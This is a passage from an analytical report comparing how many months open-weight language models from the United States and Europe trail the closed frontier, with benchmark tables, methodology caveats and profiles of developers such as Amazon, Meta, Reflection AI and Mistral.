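| Stopwatch analysis, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks | About 4 months |
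| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on the Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these estimates fall between four and seven months, which is reassuring given how different the methods are. GLM-5.2 offers the best comparison because several groups tested it. CAISI estimated that it trails the frontier by about six months overall, close to the 6.9 months from the ECI. On narrow cyber tasks, the British and American testers both found it comparable to Opus 4.6.

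The evidence on whether the lag is growing is mixed. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks was shorter than the six to ten months it had been for earlier open-weight models. The stopwatch analysis found that the lag across its benchmarks was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has been longer since. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because AISI's covers hacking, while the stopwatch analysis mostly covers general reasoning, mathematics and coding.

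All these methods measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, which can hide a large jump that open models have yet to match. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later with a lag of only four to seven months, yet CAISI judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Open models may take longer than seven months to match the April jump.

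A lag also doesn't measure whether a model is good enough for a particular job. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the frontier, but in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A model a year behind may be adequate for summarising documents.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index can also be used to calculate a lag. As with the ECI, this means listing the scores from a single version of the index by release date and finding when the frontier first rose above the open-weight model. A ranking alone is not enough to calculate the lag. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 ranked first among open models on version 4.1 of the index and third among all available models. On the ECI, at least 17 models from five developers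 score higher than GLM-5.2. If only two models were ahead of it on the Artificial Analysis index, its lag there was probably much shorter than 6.9 months. The two indexes combine different tests, and neither is the definitive measure.

### Where the numbers can go wrong

The most important caveat is that models can score higher on public benchmarks than on private ones. Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark, train on similar ones, or keep adjusting a model until its score improves. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on how Chinese labs keep up, describes "benchmaxxing" as focusing a model on test sets until its real-world performance differs meaningfully from its scores. Closed developers can do this too, but if open developers do it more, public benchmarks will make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its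 own estimate of the lag may be too short.

The private results also have flaws, some of which make the lag look too long. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the eight benchmarks counted as private, which may have raised the closed scores. The analysts still suspected, while acknowledging that this was speculation, that open models trail by even more on real work, because closed labs have more business customers and get more feedback from them. Adding four months to every country's lag would be a mistake, because the difference comes mainly from Chinese models, and labs elsewhere may tune their models more or less than Chinese labs do.

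The frontier also leaves out models that closed labs have not released. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, which makes the Chinese labs look closer than they are. For example, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. o3 was the first model to score higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore lags by 7.5 months counting from o3's release and 11.4 months counting from its announcement, although the version OpenAI previewed was not identical to the one it later released. The release date is the right one for someone choosing a model to use, since nobody outside OpenAI could use o3 before then, but the announcement date is better for judging who leads in research.

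Mixing editions of an index also causes avoidable errors. Moonshot's original Kimi K2 scores 134.84 in the October 2025 edition of the ECI table, with a lag at release of 10.0 months, but 140.60 in the May 2026 edition, with a lag of 6.8 months. Taking a model's score from one edition and the frontier's from another is worse. For example, gpt-oss-120b's May 2026 score of 140.79 would appear to beat o1's October 2025 score of 140.56. The editions also treat reasoning settings differently. The October edition lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 137.97 without extended reasoning and 142.39 with it, while the May edition gives a single score of 147.15 for every setting.

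Artificial Analysis is more open about changes to its index, which it labels with version numbers. The score of 59 for gpt-oss-120b in December 2025 came from a version earlier than 4.1, the version used for GLM-5.2, so the two models' scores are on different scales.

Some models have no score. In the May edition, these included Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, and Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere. A missing score usually means that too few testers have run the model on the right benchmarks, and is not evidence of the model's quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had no score in May but later received 149.73. A model without a score cannot shorten its country's measured lag, however good it is, so missing scores can exaggerate the lag of countries whose models get little attention from American and British testers.

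The opposite error can occur with models whose scores rest on few or contradictory results. If a model has results on only a few benchmarks, some bootstrap samples will drop its worst result and count its best one twice. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 138.89 in the May edition, but its interval runs from 136.11 to 150.69, and the upper end exceeds GPT-5's score. The original R1 scores higher, at 139.86, yet its interval ends at 145.18. Under the 5% rule, DeepSeek-V3.1 could therefore count as catching up with later frontier models than R1 does, despite its lower score. Point estimates don't reward uncertainty in this way, and anyone can check them from the table, while the 5% rule requires the bootstrap samples.

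### The record for each country

A country's lag is the lag of its best open-weight model. To keep countries comparable, each one needs the same entries, which the table shows with gpt-oss-120b as an example:

| Entry | Rule | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | Highest ECI among the country's open-weight models | The model itself, if no later American one scored higher by 28 May 2026 |
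| Release date | The day outsiders could download the weights | 5 August 2025 |
| Licence | Name and any important limit on use | Apache 2.0 |
| Base | Base model and any other component with another developer's trained weights | OpenAI's own model; no outside base known |
| Score | ECI point estimate, with the edition | 140.8, May 2026 edition |
| Lag at release | From the day the frontier passed the score to the release date | 7.6 months |
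| Lag now | The same calculation up to a stated date | 17.3 months on 28 May 2026 |
| Second measure | A different index or an independent test | 59 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2025, three points above GLM-4.6 |

The lag at release measures how close a lab's model was to the frontier when it came out, while the current lag measures how far behind the best model available to users is today. A country whose labs publish strong models but rarely can have a small lag at release and a large current lag. The current lag grows every day, so it should be reported with a date. Two current lags measured on different dates can be compared by adding the days between them to the earlier one, as long as neither country has released a better model in the meantime.

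The second measure helps catch errors in the first. The two agree fairly well for gpt-oss-120b, which scores 0.6 points below GLM-4.6 on the ECI and slightly above it on the Artificial Analysis index. If the two measures give very different lags, giving the range is more honest than averaging them. If a model has no ECI score, its lag must come from the other measure alone and is less certain. A developer's own benchmark results can serve as a last resort, but only if they are labeled as the developer's.

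## The United States

American developers publish weights for several reasons. OpenAI, Google and Meta earn their money in other ways and keep their strongest models closed. Nvidia and Amazon sell the computing power that open models run on. Startups such as Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have built their businesses around open models, while the non-profit Ai2 publishes its training data and code for researchers. These motives affect how good a model each developer is willing to give away and whether it is likely to publish another.

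| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (active at a time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | About 120 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | April 2026 | 31 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Announced May 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion) |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | 975 billion (41 billion) |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 | 30 billion |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion) |
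| Beam | Reflection AI | October 2026 | 501 billion (23 billion) |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | November 2026 | 594 billion (17 billion) |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) |

### OpenAI and Google

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. In August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has shown little sign of releasing open weights regularly. The releases it listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 include several GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no open-weight models.

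For a while, gpt-oss-120b was the leading open-weight model in the United States. In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, presented a timeline of 18 key open-weight models (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). Five are American: gpt-oss and four models from Meta. All four entries from 2026 are Chinese. The timeline is one expert's selection, but it suggests how little attention American releases were getting by then.

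Google regularly publishes Gemma models but keeps them small. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) gives Gemma 4 31B a score of 39 on the version of its Intelligence Index in use that May, which made it the second-strongest American open-weight model at the time. A model this size can run on a single well-equipped computer. Google probably loses few customers to it, because people who pay for Gemini want something much stronger.

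### Meta's turn away from open weights and back

Meta was the leading American developer of open-weight models until Llama 4, which it released in April 2025 to a poor reception. A version that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the one people could download ranked far lower. That July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

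The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a more commercial reason for Meta's turn to closed models, that it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Both motives may have played a part. Whatever the safety objection to opening Muse Spark was, it didn't last long, because Meta released an open version six months later.

Meta started with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which it published under Apache 2.0 on 10 August 2026. According to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*, Meta trained it mainly on the outputs of Muse Spark through logit distillation, in which the small model learns to match the probabilities that the large one assigns to every possible next token. This teaches the small model more than the finished text would. Meta also stored each parameter in about four bits, which cut the memory the model needs from more than 55 gigabytes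 to under 20, small enough for one consumer graphics card.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it can run on two Apple desktop computers, although these would need far more memory than most people buy. Meta gave the model extra safety training because outsiders can modify it, and said the model had met its release criteria. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta called it the most powerful open-weight model any American company had released.

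The claim was plausible at the time. When Amazon later tested both models, Muse Spark Open scored higher than Reflection's Beam on nine of twelve benchmarks and tied on one. But Meta now seems to open its models once it has something better coming. In August it was preparing a more powerful model, known internally as Watermelon, and The Indian Express reported that it was unclear whether Meta would open it.

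### Companies that sell computing power

Nvidia benefits when people run large AI models of any kind, since most run on its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced Nemotron 3 Ultra at the Computex trade show on 31 May 2026. The model scored 48 on the Artificial Analysis index, nine points above Gemma 4 31B, and became the leading American open-weight model. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, so Lambert places them between open-weight and fully open-source.

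The lead did not last. Six months later, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and none in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Amazon ran both tests, and scores this low can come from a faulty setup. But on an independent leaderboard, the model also scored only 3.0 on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work, compared with 48.5 for Beam. Apparently, a model can do well on an index in May and fail almost completely at the longer tasks that testers favour by December.

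Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family. It has also invested in Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, so it has a stake in American open models even when its own fall behind.

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model built in-house, on 1 December 2026. In its launch announcement, the company says customers wanted control over their AI, either by running a model on their own hardware or by training it on their own data (Amazon, 2026). Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Amazon is pitching Ergo to companies that worry about what an outside AI provider could learn from their prompts and code.

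Amazon also has a more obvious interest, because few customers own machines that can run a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, and many of the rest will rent them from Amazon. Its cloud service charges $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, a fifth of what Moonshot charged for Kimi K3 in July, and runs the model on Amazon's own Trainium3 chips. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, thinks open models may increase use of a company's cloud and hardware but considers it uncertain whether they will bring lasting revenue, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026).

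Amazon released Ergo under a non-standard licence. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that users may modify and redistribute the model and sell products based on it if they follow an acceptable-use policy. These terms are more permissive for cloud companies than the Kimi K3 licence, which requires many of them to sign a separate agreement.

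### Startups and non-profits

Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, so it needs good models that customers are allowed to change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the company published the model's full weights "so that people can make it their own". It also says the company trained the model from scratch. No outsider appears to have verified this, and the company used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early data.

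Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that Thinking Machines admitted Inkling was not the best model available. That is less damaging for a company that sells fine-tuning than for one that sells a model's answers, because a customer who trains a model for one job may not care how well it does other jobs.

Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, is smaller and better. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the model was available only through Tinker at first, and that the company planned to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 a week later, once outside testers had checked its safety. By December Amazon was listing it among open-weight models. Delaying the release of the weights gives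 testers a chance to find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model.

Reflection AI, which former Google DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded in 2024, makes a stronger case for openness. Its chief executive said in Constantin (2026), *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*, that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." A company that holds a model's weights, unlike one that rents a closed model, cannot lose access to it or face a higher price.

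Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and published its weights on Hugging Face eleven days later. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, the release also included compressed versions for cheaper hardware, fine-tuning code, and tools to check whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards. It came with a small drafter model that writes a quick first attempt at each answer for Beam to check, which takes less computing power than having Beam write everything.

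Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Big Test With Reflection's Beam* (2026). Reflection says Beam matches Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning while using a quarter to a third of the computing power to answer. It presents Beam as competitive with larger Chinese models rather than better than them. GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, 1.5 times as many as Beam, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*.

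Reflection appears to have reported Beam's scores honestly, but they probably make the model look stronger than it is. Reflection reported 44.4 on DeepSWE, and Amazon later measured 42.0. Reflection also reported 80.1 on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, but Amazon measured 4.5 on version 4.0.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) cites an earlier report that Reflection had held talks to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion. The American government also brokered a deal that included Reflection to build sovereign AI in South Korea, and it hopes such exports will keep other countries from choosing Chinese models. Arcee, a smaller American startup, also publishes its models' weights.

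Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, publishes the weights, data and code of its Olmo models so that other researchers can repeat or change any step of the training. This is rare; Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has at most 32 billion parameters, so it was unlikely to match the largest Chinese models.

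### How far the best American model trails the frontier

Judging by Amazon's twelve benchmarks, the lead among American open-weight models passed from Meta to Thinking Machines to Amazon in under seven weeks in late 2026. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on eleven of the twelve, and Amazon's Ergo then beat Inkling 2 Small on eleven.

Ergo had no ECI score at launch. The only American model with a score in the ECI record so far is gpt-oss-120b, whose score the frontier passed on 17 December 2024. Judged by that score alone, American open models would be 23.5 months behind on 1 December 2026, even though several much better ones had come out by then. Ergo's lag therefore has to be estimated from the results Amazon published, which should be treated with some caution.

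Amazon ran most of the tests itself, three of them on private tasks drawn from its own businesses. Some scores came from independent leaderboards, including Ergo's on AutomationBench-AA and on AA-Briefcase, which rates models on longer office assignments. The table shows these two benchmarks and two that Amazon mostly ran itself. Terminal-Bench Science contains 70 scientific research tasks.

| Model | AutomationBench-AA | AA-Briefcase | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
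|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 76.4 | 1783 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 69.5 | 1797 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 68.5 | 1570 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 73.3 | 1672 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| **Ergo** | 70.0 | 1615 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 62.2 | 1498 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 45.6 | 1527 | 67.3 | 2.9 |
| Muse Spark Open | 49.7 | 1281 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
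| Beam | 48.5 | 976 | 42.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 47.3 | 1135 | 69.2 | 6.3 |

Ergo scores higher on all twelve benchmarks than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, 7.3 months before Ergo. On nine of the twelve, Ergo scores lower than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September, 2.9 months before Ergo. On those nine, the frontier therefore passed Ergo's score between those two dates, so Ergo trailed the frontier by 2.9 to 7.3 months at release. The upper limit assumes that no model older than GPT-5.5 beats Ergo, which seems safe for most of the benchmarks.

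Amazon's table leaves out the closed models released between those dates, so it cannot narrow the range. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been released by 16 July, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. If Fable 5 scores higher than Ergo, the lag is at least 4.5 months.

Ergo beats Astra on the other three benchmarks, so its lag there could be shorter. Those three include the only two run independently, which is encouraging for Amazon. Ergo does much worse on scientific work, where Astra solved more than three times as many Terminal-Bench Science tasks.

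| Entry | United States, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | Ergo (Amazon) |
| Release date | 1 December 2026 |
| Licence | Amazon's own; commercial use allowed under an acceptable-use policy |
| Base | Amazon's own model by its account; unverified |
| Score | No ECI score at launch |
| Lag at release | 2.9 to 7.3 months, from results Amazon published |
| Lag now | The same on 1 December 2026 |
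| Second measure | Independent scores of 70.0 on AutomationBench-AA and 1615 on AA-Briefcase |

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, with 60% of the score coming from tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published, scored highest in the open-weight category with 46. This 12-point gap between the best closed and best open models was up from 3 points before the change. Some of the increase probably comes from the private tests, on which open models tend to do worse.

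Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Thinking Machines reported a score of 31 for Inkling 2 Small ten days after version 5 came out, so that score is presumably from version 5 too. Artificial Analysis has since made a minor revision, 5.0.1, which uses the same nine tests.

Ergo's index score can be estimated from the scores of two other models. Amazon published results for three tests that make up 30% of the index: AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench Science. Weighted as in the index, they put Ergo 4 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro and 7 points above Inkling 2 Small. If the models tied on the rest of the index, Ergo would score about 42 based on Kimi's score and 38 based on Inkling's. They won't tie exactly, and Amazon's test setup may differ from Artificial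 Analysis's, but around 40 is a reasonable guess.

| Model | Index version 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, best American closed model | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best Chinese open model | 46 |
| Ergo, best American open model | About 40 (estimate) |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 |

Ergo, the best American open model, is roughly one to four months behind its Chinese rivals. It beats GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, on eleven of the twelve benchmarks, but loses on eight to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was available by late October.

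The comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro also depends heavily on who wrote the test. Kimi wins eight of the nine public benchmarks, while Ergo wins all three of Amazon's private ones. Inkling 2 Small, which Amazon had no reason to favour, shows a similar pattern, beating GLM-5.3 on two of the three private tests but only two of the nine public ones. Amazon may have trained Ergo for the kind of work it planned to test, even if it kept the tasks themselves out of the training data, but that would not explain Inkling's results. Chinese developers may be tuning their models to public benchmarks more than American ones do, in which case the true gap is smaller than the gap in public scores.

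### Is America behind by choice?

Some Americans argue that their country trails in open models only because its best labs prefer not to publish their weights. The evidence for this is strong but limited. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places when version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 now leads the best Chinese open model by 19 points. If Anthropic published Fable 5.2's weights, the United States would have the best open-weight model in the world by a wide margin.

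Anthropic has good commercial reasons not to publish its weights, since any cloud company could then sell the same model. American labs also have more to lose than Chinese ones. An analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited by UA.News, found that American models received more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025. But on OpenRouter, where developers can switch models easily, Chinese labs accounted for 73% of the tokens in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, and American labs for 19%. A lab with few paying customers abroad gives up less by publishing its weights and may attract some users by doing so.

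American labs trail in open-weight models by choice, but to take the lead, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to release the weights of a model close to the ones it currently sells. Releasing models they no longer need would not be enough, because Kimi K3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5 on all twelve of Amazon's benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.8 on eleven.

The argument also does not explain why the American companies that do publish have trailed. Reflection AI did not choose to trail. It had thousands of Nvidia's best chips, and its whole business depends on a good open model, yet its model Beam scores below GLM-5.3 on all twelve benchmarks. Beam is, however, a young company's first model and was designed to be cheap to run, while Moonshot had been releasing models for years before K3.

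Zuckerberg offered another explanation when he released Muse Glimmer. He said American labs had to comply with many more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and asked the government to reduce them. He may be partly right, but OpenAI and Anthropic also work under American law, and they have the strongest models in the world. Data rules could still hurt open developers more if closed labs can make up for them with money and what they learn from their customers. Meta would benefit from looser rules whether or not the current ones are the cause, so Zuckerberg has an interest in making this argument.

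Amazon's Ergo is the best test so far of what happens when a large American company decides to compete. Business Today reports that Amazon built it in about six months, after a reorganisation that brought its AI and chip teams together. Ergo beat every other American open model Amazon tested and one of the two Chinese ones, GLM-5.3. This suggests that the American lag was largely due to the richest companies' lack of interest. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is still ahead on the public benchmarks, even though Amazon was trying to win. Matching the Chinese labs will take sustained work as well as a decision to publish, and Amazon says it will keep training larger models.

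## France and the rest of Europe

Europe's strongest open-weight models come from one company, Mistral AI in Paris. Many of the others come from publicly funded universities and research centres, which have usually had goals other than ranking highly. Comparing Mistral with Amazon or Moonshot makes sense, but the number of months a public project trails the frontier captures little of what it is trying to do.

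### What Mistral has opened and what it has kept closed

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. Contrary Research's *Mistral AI* reports that by January 2024 the company had hired more than half of the team behind Meta's LLaMA. Mistral released its first model, the seven-billion-parameter Mistral 7B, in September 2023 and claimed it was better than models twice its size. Developers abroad, including South Korea's Upstage, later built on it.

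Mistral has never opened everything, and it has changed its mind about its largest models more than once:

| Model | Date | Parameters (active at a time) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Open weights, research licence |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
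| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion (49 billion) | Open weights, licence unconfirmed |

Its mid-sized models followed a similar path. Medium 3, from May 2025, was closed, while the later Medium 3.5 has open weights.

Large 2's research licence prohibited commercial use without a separate agreement. Mistral (2024) lists the model as retired since March 2025, but researchers who downloaded its 123 billion parameters can still run it.

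Mistral also has a *Modified MIT License*, which denies all rights to any company with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month, and to that company's employees. A bank that wanted a coding assistant for one small team would be over the limit, because the licence counts all of the bank's revenue. The familiar name is misleading, since Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 only requires the most successful products to display the model's name.

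Large 3 came with none of these restrictions. Mistral (2025) announced it on 2 December 2025 together with three small models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all under Apache 2.0. Mistral did not release the training data, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on the data for pretraining or fine-tuning.

On the day of the release, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of "open-washing", or passing off open weights as open source. He pointed out that the company had recently signed an Open Source Initiative letter supporting open data, and argued that its publicity drew attention away from smaller European projects that do publish their data. He also wrote that nobody can truly evaluate a model's performance, or test its legal compliance, without documented data. The claim about performance goes too far, since outsiders routinely test models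 using only their weights. The claim about legal compliance is harder to dismiss, because a publisher cannot reliably tell from the weights whether Mistral trained on its books.

Mistral probably opens its best models for commercial reasons. A closed model that trails OpenAI's is hard to sell, especially when Chinese companies give away better ones. A European supplier can instead sell hosting, customisation and some assurance that nobody will cut the customer off. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral also offers a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which is one of the eleven models listed on Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page.

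### Money and chips

In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion. That valuation is high for a European startup but modest for a developer of frontier models. Reflection AI later held talks at a valuation of $25 billion, before it had released Beam.

Mistral's computing capacity has grown too. It trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that it used 3,800 newer Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4, in its own European data centres. The newer chips are considerably faster, so capacity grew by a larger proportion than the number of chips.

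Reflection had almost three times as many chips for Beam's reinforcement learning as Mistral used for Large 4, yet Large 4 is much better at coding. These chip counts don't account for how long each company used the chips, and Beam has fewer than half as many active parameters as Large 4, but having fewer chips did not stop Mistral from overtaking its American rival.

The data centres make Mistral less dependent on American cloud companies. It still depends on an American company for the chips inside them.

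### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights for 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). It released them on Hugging Face two days late, on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model left the preview stage and became generally available on 5 November (Mistral, 2026).

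The licence for Mistral Large 4 is unclear. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that during the preview, Mistral's announcement used the word "open-weight" six times, while its documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". The predecessor's entry read "Apache 2.0". Mistral's release post calls the model "fully open-weight", which means people can download it but doesn't specify what they may do with it. Almost anyone can build a business on Large 4 if Mistral chose Apache 2.0 again, but large companies need a separate deal to use the model if Mistral went back to its modified MIT licence. Companies should check the licence file supplied with the weights before they commit to the model.

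Large 4 reads text and images and can take in a million tokens at once. Its layers hold 128 experts, and it sends each token through four of them plus one that every token shares. Maier explains that its active parameters are given as either 49 billion, for the main network alone, or 52 billion, which includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. A compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, which a mid-sized company could afford.

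Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure, but no outsider appears to have checked this. The claim should also cover the model's 1.6-billion-parameter vision encoder, since Naver had borrowed the vision encoder for its own model from Alibaba.

During the three weeks between the preview and the release, Mistral gave Large 4 more reinforcement learning. This raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%, one point above GLM-5.3. Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. In blind comparisons by the company Surge, graders preferred its code to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time and to Kimi K3's equally often, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 78% of the time.

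Mistral's lead on Terminal-Bench lasted six days, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Kimi had already scored 67% when Artificial Analysis tested it in October. Mistral's other coding claim was doubtful from the start. The company ranked its model first on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code, with 19.7% against 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had reported 28% for an updated version of the same DeepSeek model. Artificial Analysis used its own testing software, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but Mistral seems to have compared its model with the older DeepSeek version.

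Mistral also described Large 4 as the strongest open model for cyber defence. Its 79% score on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair bugs in real software, fits that claim, although Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is level with it. On the broader Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, however, Mistral's own chart places Large 4 third with 51%, behind DeepSeek's model at 57% and Xiaomi's at 56%. In Mistral's tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models tested, but users can train it to stop refusing.

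A third claim, that Large 4 was the best open model built in the West, held up better. Its main American rivals at the end of October were Muse Spark Open and Beam, which score 6% and 3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Mistral's chart. But the claim was out of date within weeks. Large 4 scores 26 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Inkling 2 Small, announced in early November, scores 31, and Amazon's Ergo would score about 40.

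Large 4 also costs more to use than its token price suggests. At $2.10 per million output tokens, it is cheaper than Ergo and a seventh of what Moonshot charged for Kimi K3, but a model that needs many tokens can be expensive even at a low rate. Artificial Analysis calculates that Large 4 costs $2.06 for an average task in its index. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task in October and scored 55. Customers therefore have little reason to choose Large 4 over the best closed models on price alone. The remaining reasons are control over the model and a European supplier.

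### How far Large 4 trails the frontier

The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). It was still the best model of any kind from outside the United States and China. On version 5, which Artificial Analysis introduced three weeks later with harder tests, the same preview scores 25.

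One of those Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, can be used to estimate how far Large 4 trails the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed to stay comparable over time, to find when a closed model first matched each major open one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 27 July, so a closed model first matched it on 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 outscored the Large 4 preview on version 4.3. If the Progress Index ranks the two models in the same order, the frontier had passed Large 4's level by 23 April at the latest, and Large 4 was at least 6.2 months behind when its weights came out.

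The extra training could weaken this estimate if it lifted the final model past Kimi K3, but it does not seem to have raised the overall level much. On version 5 of the index, the released model scores 26, one point above the preview. Terminal-Bench makes up a tenth of the index, so a 13-point gain there is enough to explain the whole improvement. Mistral made the model better at coding, quicker and cheaper to run, but not noticeably stronger elsewhere.

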